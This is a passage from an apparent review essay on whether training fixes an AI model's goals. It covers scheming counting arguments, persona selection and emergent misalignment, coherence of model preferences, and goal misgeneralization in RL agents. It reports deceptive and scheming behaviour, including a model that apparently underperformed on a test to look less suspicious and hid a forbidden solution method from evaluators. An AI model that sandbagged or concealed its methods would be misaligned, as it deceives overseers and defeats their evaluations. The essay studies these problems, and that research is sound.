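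Carlsmith had anticipated part of the objection. He notes that people build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car. Even if schemers' goals outnumbered the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, a training process that halved the remaining possibilities at each step would need only 100 extra steps to make up the difference, and large training runs may have more than a million. He also compares the problem to guessing where someone went for dinner. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is weak evidence that the person ate Chinese food, because they may prefer Mexican. He therefore relies on a looser, "hazy" version of the argument: many routes lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answer that people once had the same intuition about models memorising their training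 data.

Belrose and Pope's addition example refutes a simple argument from counting possible goals. It is weaker evidence about which goal a network will learn, because the network's new sums came from the same range as its training sums. Goals that agree throughout the training distribution differ only outside it, where the hundred BERTs also disagreed most sharply. Belrose and Pope also cite research in which performance carried over to test sets that looked fairly different, so good generalization often extends beyond the training distribution. How often that holds for goals depends on the weights, which nobody in this exchange measured. Belrose and Pope estimate the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's 25% estimate covers a narrower class of systems, but most of the gap comes from different guesses about which goals training tends to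 produce.

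## The case that prior learning settles what the data leave open

Even when many goals fit the training data, every training run can produce the same one if the learner's inductive bias strongly favours it. Some researchers argue that large language models have such a bias because of what they learn before fine-tuning. By then a model has already learned detailed concepts of good and bad conduct from an enormous amount of human writing, and on their view these concepts settle most of what the fine-tuning data leave open.

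### Bayes' rule when two goals fit equally well

Let A and B be two goals that a trained model might have. Bayes' rule gives the odds of A against B once the data are in:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last fraction is the prior odds, meaning the odds before seeing the data. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under each goal. If both goals lead to the same actions in every training example, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Prior odds of 99 to 1 then stay at 99 to 1, however many training examples there are.

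Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, applied this to neural networks. Their prior is the probability that an untrained network with randomly drawn weights computes a given function. If training removes every error on the training set, the likelihood is 1 for each function that fits and 0 for the rest, so any difference in posterior probability between the functions that fit comes from the prior. Real training does not draw weights at random, but an earlier comparison that Mingard and colleagues cite found that, to a first approximation, it reaches each function with the same probability as drawing random weights until the network fits the training set.

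Reinforcement learning can follow the same rule. When developers fine-tune a language model this way, they often add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model's output probabilities. As Belrose and Pope note in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, this amounts to Bayesian inference with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If π₀(y) is the probability that the pretrained model gives answer y, r(y) is the reward for that answer and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

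π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had before training. An answer that starts at 99-to-1 against another reaches even odds only if its reward is higher by β ln 99, or about 4.6β. The formula applies to answers, not goals, and actual training only approaches this optimum.

Suppose separate training runs arrive at goals in proportion to the prior odds, and those odds are 99 to 1 for the intended goal. Ten retrained models will all have the intended goal about 90% of the time, even though the data don't favour it. If the prior is equally concentrated on an unintended goal, all ten will have that goal just as often. Comparing them will not expose it, much as comparing the hundred BERTs would not have exposed the error they all made on passive sentences.

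### Simplicity bias

The best-studied inductive bias of neural networks is a preference for simple functions. Mingard and colleagues demonstrated it with functions that take seven binary digits and return 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a list of 128 answers. Training on 64 of the inputs leaves the other 64 answers open, so 2⁶⁴ functions (about 18 billion billion) fit the training set perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than guessing on the remaining inputs. Trained networks did much better when the target function was simple, meaning that a short description, such as "copy the first digit", generates all its answers.

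To check that the bias was responsible, the researchers weakened it. Networks with a certain type of artificial neuron lose some of their simplicity bias when their initial weights are drawn from a wider distribution. These networks also fitted the training set perfectly, but they made many more errors on other inputs when the target was simple. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this bias was too weak because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of description. A bias that halves a function's probability for each extra bit cancels this growth, and a weaker one leaves complex functions with most of the probability.

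This experiment only partly supports the idea that a learner's bias settles the outcome. The same network, trained from a thousand initialisations, still learned many different functions. With the strong bias towards simplicity, the most common function was typically simpler than the target. If a model's goals were oversimplified in the same way, the result would look like a proxy goal.

Whether good values count as simple depends on the language used to describe them. Belrose and Pope complain that people use "simple" loosely, and that "simpler" can end up meaning "more likely". For a pretrained model, a natural measure of a behaviour's simplicity is how little the model has to change to produce it. A program that described an honest and helpful expert from scratch would be huge, but a model that has already learned from millions of documents by and about such people might need only a small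 adjustment to behave like one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) accordingly challenges the assumption that pretraining produces a fairly neutral base whose values come from later training.

### The persona account

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the most detailed version of this idea. They first observe that predicting text about people requires a model of those people. In one of their examples, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a language model has to represent what he wants and what he might do about it. They use the term "personas" for the characters that a model learns to simulate, which include real people, fictional characters and the robots of science fiction. On their account, an AI assistant is roughly a character in a dialogue that the language model continues, and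 fine-tuning refines the model's picture of that character.

For any training example with input x and output y, they ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" They predict that training on the example will make the assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, the account treats fine-tuning as Bayes' rule applied to characters. The table uses invented numbers to work through a case of training on bad medical advice.

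| Character | Prior | Chance of giving such advice | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious expert | 97% | 0.1% | 16% | 0.1% |
| Careless adviser | 2% | 10% | 34% | 18% |
| Malicious adviser | 1% | 30% | 50% | 82% |

Neither example is about money, but a malicious adviser would also give harmful financial advice, so the model's answers about money get worse too. This is how the account explains emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. If the user had asked for a wrong answer, perhaps to write a quiz, the expert would have supplied one as readily as the others. The example would then be ambiguous, so the expert would keep the 97%.

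Marks and colleagues think training works through personas because reusing machinery is easier than building it. They compare this to the evolution of vertebrates, which adapted the same forelimb bones to many purposes. However, they think the strictest form of the account is somewhat too strong, partly because researchers have found a few internal features that exist only in fine-tuned models.

The main evidence from inside a model comes from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They studied OpenAI's GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They trained the tool on pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly, which they named "toxic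 persona", responds most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially raising its activity made the original model misbehave, and lowering it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning amplifies such a persona, along with its other habits, because the persona makes the bad answers more probable and so lowers the loss.

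They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, which gives the model only one number for each answer. That is very little information for building a broadly malicious character, so they infer that the character was "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already had a representation of it.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text that matched the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the features come from such stories, though only retraining without them could show that they are the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) reports that independently fine-tuned models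 converge on nearly the same internal direction. A concentrated prior would produce this kind of agreement, although here the models agree on something bad.

### Which values travel together

If fine-tuning selects a character, values that occur together in people and in fiction should change together. Marks and colleagues apply this to a common task, teaching an assistant to keep its developer's instructions confidential. The assistant could deny having any instructions, or it could say that it can't disclose them. Both answers keep the instructions confidential, but the denial is a lie. The persona account therefore predicts that training on denials will make the assistant more willing to lie about other things. A theory on which training teaches each behaviour separately would predict no such effect.

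The groupings should also be finer than a single scale from good to evil, and Wang and colleagues found some evidence that they are. Models fine-tuned on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those fine-tuned on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Obviously wrong advice produced more absurd or satirical answers than subtly wrong advice. It also raised the activity of a feature for sarcasm in fiction, though that comparison used only one seed per dataset. No model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern from any single feature, so if fine-tuning selects characters, it seems to select mixtures of them.

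### Whether good values are a favoured solution

Pretraining text contains villains as well as helpful experts, so the persona account does not by itself imply a good outcome. Optimists also need to claim that good values are especially easy to learn and act on. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) bases this claim on how language works. A promise binds the speaker, an accusation calls for a response, and an excuse admits that there was a standard to meet. The essay argues that a model must learn these relations to predict text well, so it learns norms as it becomes competent. It calls the result a "normative prior", from which later training selects. Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, similarly argues that models learn good and bad in pretraining and that further training quickly pushes them towards the good.

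Quintin Pope also argues that human values are easy for a model to learn and to connect to its decisions, so models will become aligned before they are capable enough to destroy civilization. That would weaken Hubinger and colleagues' argument that training reaches proxies first, since a pretrained model already has a concept of the intended goal when fine-tuning begins.

But the prior also includes people's bad behavior. An essay from the Cosmos Institute discusses Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which appeared to underperform on at least one test to look less suspicious. In rare cases, it found an answer by a forbidden method and then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. The essay likens this conduct to the shortcuts people take under pressure, and concedes that models inherit "all of us", not just the best. The comparison makes the failures easier to understand but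 does not make them safe, since a model that conceals things for familiar human reasons still deceives its evaluators.

John Wentworth separated two questions in an earlier essay also called *Alignment By Default*: whether a powerful model would learn human values from unlabelled data, and whether later training would use those values. He thought alignment by default was plausible but gave it only about a 10% chance. Most of the current disagreement is about the second question.

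### Knowing what people want

Nate Soares accepts that an AI will be able to work out what people want but denies that it will care by default. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), he imagines training an AI on detailed records of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts. The AI might reproduce his ways of thinking perfectly and use them to notice that it is not human. It might then consider what its own motivations are and how far they overlap with those of the people trying to use it. The same patterns of thought could produce quite different results in a system with other motives. Cosmos Institute concedes a version of this difficulty, noting that being able to play a saint does not make an actor one.

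In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares argues that capabilities generalize better than alignment. One explanation is that an AI will run into evidence of its factual mistakes but not of mistakes in its values. If it has learned a slightly wrong rule for converting currencies, its accounts will fail to balance, and it will have a reason to find the error whatever it is trying to do. But if it has learned to value people's approval instead of their welfare, pursuing approval will keep producing approval, and it will find no discrepancy that it wants to fix. Competence also helps on almost every training task, so even badly designed tasks tend to teach it, whereas good values improve the score only where the feedback tracks them accurately.

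Inaccurate feedback can also overturn a favourable prior, because the prior decides the outcome only if the two goals fit the data exactly equally well. For example, the prior odds might be 99 to 1 for a goal of helping people over a goal of pleasing the graders. If the graders have a slight weakness for flattery, each example might be 1.01 times as probable under the second goal. The odds would then be even after about 460 independent examples, since 1.01⁴⁶² ≈ 99, and fine-tuning sets are often much larger than that. Pretraining also doesn't obviously favour helping over pleasing, because human writing is full of flatterers too. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* adds that graders choose between outputs, so they could prefer a smart system's outputs even if they would not prefer the system itself.

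Pope replied to Soares in the discussion beneath the *Quick takes*. He said his claim was about how easily training connects values to decisions, and that Soares had misread it as a claim about knowledge. He also rejected Soares's comparison with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced a species that invented birth control. Pope thought evolution and machine learning work too differently for anyone to predict one from the other.

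The steering experiments give Pope some support. When Wang and colleagues changed the activity of a persona feature, the model's conduct changed, not just its ability to describe such conduct. So at least some representations of character influence decisions in current models. But the experiments used ordinary chat questions, where the model had nothing to gain from departing from its role, while Soares worries about a much more capable system with real opportunities to pursue something else.

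### What would count against each side

If prior learning settles a model's values, repeated fine-tuning of the same pretrained model should produce the same values, even when the data are ambiguous. Large differences between random seeds would count against this view. So would evidence that the same fine-tuning taught the same values after the earlier training was changed, for example by adding a stage of midtraining on documents about AI. Cosmos Institute proposes testing whether developers could align an agent that had never learned from human-generated content as easily as they align a language model. If they could, pretraining on human text would explain little of the language model's alignment.

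The persona account would be hard to defend if models regularly acted in ways that no person or fictional character would. Marks and colleagues think much heavier reinforcement learning could produce such behavior, since networks have learned to play Go at a superhuman level without human examples to imitate. A rival explanation of the existing evidence is that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, rather than selecting one of them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep giving its earlier answers when playing various characters. If the assistant still became malicious, that would show that selection can occur without the damage. Otherwise, the persona account would lose much of its support from emergent misalignment.

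It is harder to say what evidence would count against the pessimists. Soares argues that good behavior in today's models is weak evidence about more capable ones, just as squirrels' failure to invent birth control is weak evidence about what smarter squirrels would do. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that he and Yudkowsky offer no theory that data could refute. The objection is fair for current chatbots, but a claim about more capable systems can have content before anyone is able to test it. Pessimists would have to moderate their view if increasingly capable models kept their values when they had a real chance to gain by abandoning them and no way to tell that anyone was testing them.

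Garriga-Alonso thinks some of this evidence already exists. He argues that models too weak to take over the world are also too weak to hide plans to do so in their written reasoning, and that nobody has seen them make any. This is a reasonable inference about the models he discusses, but it gets weaker as models become better at concealment. The incidents with Claude Mythos suggest that some models already conceal smaller things.

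## The case that there may be no single goal to learn

Some people doubt that a trained model ends up with a goal at all. They think it may have many separate dispositions, each controlling its behavior in certain situations, in which case the question "which goal did it learn?" has no answer. By contrast, people who think training leaves a model's goals open and people who think prior learning settles them mostly agree that the model ends up with some goal.

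Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed the best-known version of this idea, called shard theory, to explain human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from a research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, such as the decision to visit. The result is a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. Someone could have one shard for friends and another for food without maximizing any overall quantity. Udell and Noosphere89, on the Alignment Forum, describe the same process in neural networks, where reward strengthens a computation that steers behaviour and similar inputs then trigger it more easily.

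*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports a small example, a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the same area. The researchers gave it 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and that old location, and it went to the cheese about 71% of the time. Features of the maze, such as the straight-line distance to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82% accuracy. Nearby cheese seems to activate a goal of reaching the cheese, and when the cheese is farther away, a goal of reaching the old location often takes over. But one could also say that the network has a single goal that trades cheese off against distance.

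### From behaviour to goals

The maze example involves two separate gaps. The first, which most work on underspecification is about, is between the training data and what the model learns. The second is between the model's behaviour and the goal an observer ascribes to it. Knowing everything a model would do in every possible situation would close the first gap but not the second.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) analyzes the second gap for a machine that tries to infer what a person wants by watching them. The paper models the person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Together they produce a policy π, so p(R) = π, and the machine observes only π.

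Suppose a man signs up for a gym every January and then spends every evening on the sofa. At least four pairs fit this behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | To be fit, and to be comfortable | Plans sensibly, then gives in to temptation |
| Rational | To sign up in January and sit on the sofa in the evening | Always takes the best action |
| Anti-rational | The exact opposite | Always takes the worst action |
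| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule whatever he wants |

The last three are degenerate, and anyone can construct them for any behaviour. The rational planner maximises a reward R that is 1 for whatever the man does in each situation and 0 for everything else. The anti-rational planner minimises −R, which produces the same actions because minimising −R is the same as maximising R. The indifferent planner produces π from every reward function, including one that is zero everywhere.

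Every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. Observing more environments reduces the ambiguity between rewards that agree in one environment, but it does not reduce the ambiguity here, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. They also show that this ambiguity can lead to large losses, because whatever a helpful machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

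All four pairs predict the same actions until the planner changes. If the man became better at resisting temptation, he would go to the gym according to the biased reading but stay on the sofa according to the rational one. Developers face the same problem when they train an AI model to plan better, because they cannot tell from its old behaviour which parts were aims and which were mistakes.

### Why simplicity does not help

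Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the natural response, choosing the simplest explanation, favours the degenerate pairs. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Suppose the shortest program for the man's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. Any pair that fits has to reproduce that behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter. A degenerate pair adds only an instruction such as "reward whatever he does", which might take 20 bits. The biased pair also has to specify how strong the temptation is, when it occurs and which of his actions count as lapses. If that takes 100 extra bits and each bit halves a pair's prior probability, the degenerate pair is 2⁸⁰ times as probable. Even if the biased pair were very short, reversing both its planner and its reward would take only a few more bits, so we could not use simplicity to distinguish what the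 man wants from the opposite.

The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which a single character stands for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is complex. They point to the detail in human biases (for example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine) and to people's disagreement about what is rational.

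People nonetheless often agree about what somebody wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation, and suggest building such assumptions into machines. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) had already done this in a simple grid world. Its algorithm assumed that people may have false beliefs and may overvalue immediate rewards, then inferred their preferences, beliefs and biases together. Its conclusions resembled those of human judges. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested algorithms that learn the bias from data. These algorithms did better than the standard assumptions for some simulated people who overvalued the present, but assuming perfect rationality worked better for some people whose choices contained no random noise.

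*Human irrationality* (2021) argues that, with the right assumptions, irrational behaviour can even be informative. A perfectly consistent person who prefers tea chooses it every time, whether the preference is slight or strong. Someone who chooses with some randomness might pick tea 55% of the time if the preference is slight and 95% of the time if it is strong, so their choices show how strong the preference is.

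*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes combining tests of behaviour with probes of a model's internal representations. If researchers found an internal estimate of how good each outcome is, and altering it changed the model's choices, the indifferent reading would become hard to defend.

### Evidence that language models have coherent values

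Whether today's models have anything as unified as a goal is partly an empirical question. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the strongest evidence that models do. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 language models to choose between two at a time. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions to estimate how often a model preferred one outcome to the other.

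They then tried to explain all of a model's choices with one set of scores. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If the scores predict choices that the researchers left out when fitting them, the preferences are coherent in the sense that a single ranking explains them.

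The fit improved as models got larger. Larger models were also more transitive, meaning that if they preferred A to B and B to C, they were more likely to prefer A to C. Random choices would violate transitivity for a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The rankings also barely changed when the researchers translated the questions, added typos or put the questions after long software logs.

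No developer would have chosen some of the values. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If that is a real preference, training has produced an unintended value that ordinary conversation does not reveal.

### Evidence that the values depend on the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of nationalities with GPT-4o and added a neutral option. The model chose "no preference" for every pair of the 11 countries. On a scale without the neutral option, it again ranked some countries above others. In a separate test with opinion surveys, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words often changed models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

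Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. When asked to choose between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o picked whichever option came first, but it always chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. They interpreted the order-dependent choices as indifference, and averaging over both orders turns them into a 50–50 split. But averaging does not remove a tie-break that depends on content, such as a slight lean towards poorer countries. GPT-4o may value lives equally and break ties consistently, or it may value them unequally and have learned to deny it. Its answers fit both interpretations, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described.

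Deployment usually involves a larger change than rewording a question. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no context. The models' broad priorities held across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings of 50 outcomes. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which models traded one for the other differed by a factor of about 2.5 between contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one person's death for six of the seven world regions where that person might live. It did not do this for any region when it was writing a news article or Reddit post, or when it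 had no context.

Some of these changes might not be changes in values. A model writing a Reddit post may be predicting what a Reddit user would say, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate such predictions from changes in values. The distinction would matter less on the persona account, in which the assistant is itself a character that context helps to select.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a stricter test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. The paper used 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the resulting sequences never moved in the wrong direction as the versions improved. The models nearly always ranked the versions correctly when comparing them with each other,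 so the failures did not come from misunderstanding the ladder.

Larger models did not reliably do better. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25% of the time, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. Reasoning raised all three scores, with the smallest model reaching 58%. The test has a weakness, because one small dip is enough to fail a sequence, while a model that doesn't respond to the improvements at all passes. The highest scorer, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, had notably flat curves and the fewest statistically significant upward trends. By a more lenient measure, most sequences were close to a steady rise.

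A model's choices can also be coherent without influencing anything else it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that a single ranking predicted 94% of held-out choices across seven models. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the incentives.

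| First prompt compared with second | Share of judgements favouring the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, or no cause | 40.5% |

The models could work harder, but they did not do so for a chance at a preferred outcome. An assistant that does its best for every user would show the same result, so this does not prove that the preferences are empty. The drop in quality for harmful causes suggests that some values do affect the work. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in strategic games, where models gave less weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment than they did in dedicated preference tests.

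Human choices also depend on context. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt stressed pleasure instead of usefulness, and such cues are known to shift people's choices in the same direction. Few would conclude from this that people have no values. The models' choices look more like those of a person with firm broad priorities and unsettled views on detailed trade-offs than like random answers or the output of a single utility function.

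### How loose values would change the threat

If a model's values depend on context, it could do harm without having a hidden goal. A developer might test it thoroughly in one setting, find nothing wrong, and then deploy it in another where it has a different disposition. An average misalignment score would be of little help in predicting this, since models with the same score can misbehave in quite different ways.

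Long-term deception, however, would be less likely. Hubinger and colleagues describe a deceptive model that behaves well in training to protect an aim it will pursue after deployment. A model whose disposition switches off when the context changes cannot carry out such a plan. But a model whose aim lasts for only one long task could still do serious damage during that task.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure to expect. They split a model's error into two parts:

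error = bias² + variance

A delivery robot that always stops three doors past the right house has a bias of 3, a variance of 0 and a mean squared error of 9. A second robot stops three doors past the house half the time and three doors short the other half. Its average position is correct, so its bias is 0, but its variance and mean squared error are both 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first robot and 1 for the second. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would resemble the first robot.

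Hägele and colleagues sampled models' answers at least 30 times on most tasks, which included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones. The researchers therefore expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal.

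Hägele and colleagues measure incoherence as variance's share of total error, so it can rise while a model improves. If squared bias falls from 50 to 5 and variance from 50 to 15, total error drops from 100 to 20, but incoherence rises from 50% to 75%. Most of their tasks also had clear right answers, and they believe that training rewarded the right thing on those tasks. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. Random variation on one question also differs from dependence on context. A model could act consistently within each context and still have no goal that covers all of them, and resampling its answers to the same question would not reveal this.

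### Whether long tasks will make agents more unified

The main reply is that loose values may be temporary. Companies increasingly train models to complete long tasks, and an agent that keeps changing its aims will finish fewer tasks. Inconsistent preferences can also waste resources. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could pay for three swaps and end up with what it had at the start. Shard theory also allows for greater unity. Udell and Noosphere89 suggest that sophisticated shards could negotiate with each other, and a stable bargain among them might look much like one goal. The effect of reasoning in Ajayi and colleagues' experiment modestly supports this reply.

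Agents in 2026 have still struggled to stick to a goal. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a given number of valid items from software repositories. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed many of the 50-item tasks, but with 100 items they completed only three of nine attempts in each condition. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of long-task agents by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), lists similar failures, such as forgetting earlier decisions and drifting from the assigned goal. These failures of persistence may not last, because developers have strong commercial reasons to fix them.

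Hägele and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt that there is a single goal to learn. They expect systems that steadily optimize one fixed quantity to appear only with considerable effort, because such systems are a vanishingly small fraction of all those that could produce a sequence of actions. Like the counting arguments for scheming that Belrose and Pope criticized, this one is weakened by the fact that training does not pick systems at random. Training on long tasks could also supply the effort needed to produce an optimizer. But it would reward persistence in any aim that gets the task done, so the data might still not determine which of a model's dispositions comes to dominate.

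## Trained agents that pursued a different goal

Reinforcement learning is the easiest place to check whether a trained system has learned the wrong goal, because the programmers write the reward themselves. When InstructGPT gave advice on shoplifting, nobody could be sure what its human raters had rewarded, but there is no such doubt about a video game that gives 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else.

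In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first demonstrations with neural networks. They trained small networks, starting from random weights, to play simple games from only the pixels on the screen. A program generated a huge number of different levels for each game, so the networks could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

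### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

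This failure needs careful measurement because an agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. The trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and at not getting stuck, which could easily account for the difference. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Shah and colleagues also reproduced the result, using a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. Their agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

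The training levels fit two goals exactly, since reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end were the same event. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm to produce two candidate rewards, one for each goal, from the training levels and some unrewarded play in the new levels. A person then identified the correct reward by choosing between two pictures. An agent trained on that reward got the coin in 71.70% of the new levels, so a single binary choice supplied much of the information missing from the original training.

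Changing a few training levels also helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of them, agents ran past it far less often. This gave agents only a tiny incentive to pursue the coin. If an agent that always runs right still gets the coin in 59% of those levels, it loses about 0.02 × 0.41, or less than 1%, of the available reward by ignoring the coin. The training data for the hundred BERTs contained a much smaller share of counterexamples, and most of those models learned the word-overlap rule. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that if levels that distinguish two goals are rare enough, a policy that pursues the wrong goal is still close to optimal by the usual standard.

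### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues found the same failure in a maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese. They trained agents with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agents ignored it and went to the corner.

Varying the cheese's position slightly in training did not solve the problem. The researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region near the corner, then enlarged the region in steps. Agents did better as the region grew, but they still relied on the corner until the region was quite large, even though the corner was no longer a perfect guide. By contrast, moving 2% of the coins had a large effect. One likely reason is that going to the corner is still a good way to find cheese near it, whereas a coin in the middle of a level gives no reward to an agent that jumps over it.

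In a second version of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line that could be anywhere, so it could not rely on location. When tested with a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials (leaving out mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted the agent to seek lines, it had learned the wrong goal, but nothing in its training had indicated that shape mattered more than colour.

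In the third game, opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could be used. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. The extra trips probably reduced the agents' reward only slightly, because rewards lost just 0.1% of their value with each step of delay. A detour of 60 steps would reduce the value of a chest by about 6%. More seriously, an agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues give no rates for either mistake. They suggest that agents learn to seek keys partly because keys are more common than rewards and so give agents a target more often.

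### Two proxies in one agent

Each agent had two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated how much reward the agent would collect from its current position onward. Training used the critic's estimates to judge the actor's choices, so one might expect the actor to move toward positions the critic rated highly.

Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned in CoinRun by giving it 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then altered the game so that the agent could walk through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had always been in training, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

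The designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but the critic learned to value the wall and the actor learned to go right, even though both used the same processed image and were trained together. Someone inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. Correcting the critic might not have been enough to fix the agent's behavior, because the actor did not follow the critic faithfully. Even a system this simple may not have a single learned goal.

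### A bad guide and a pointless question

Langosco and colleagues designed their games to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues found an instance of it in an agent that other researchers had built to learn by watching a partner. This agent, described earlier, kept following its partner around the coloured spheres even when the partner visited them in the wrong order.

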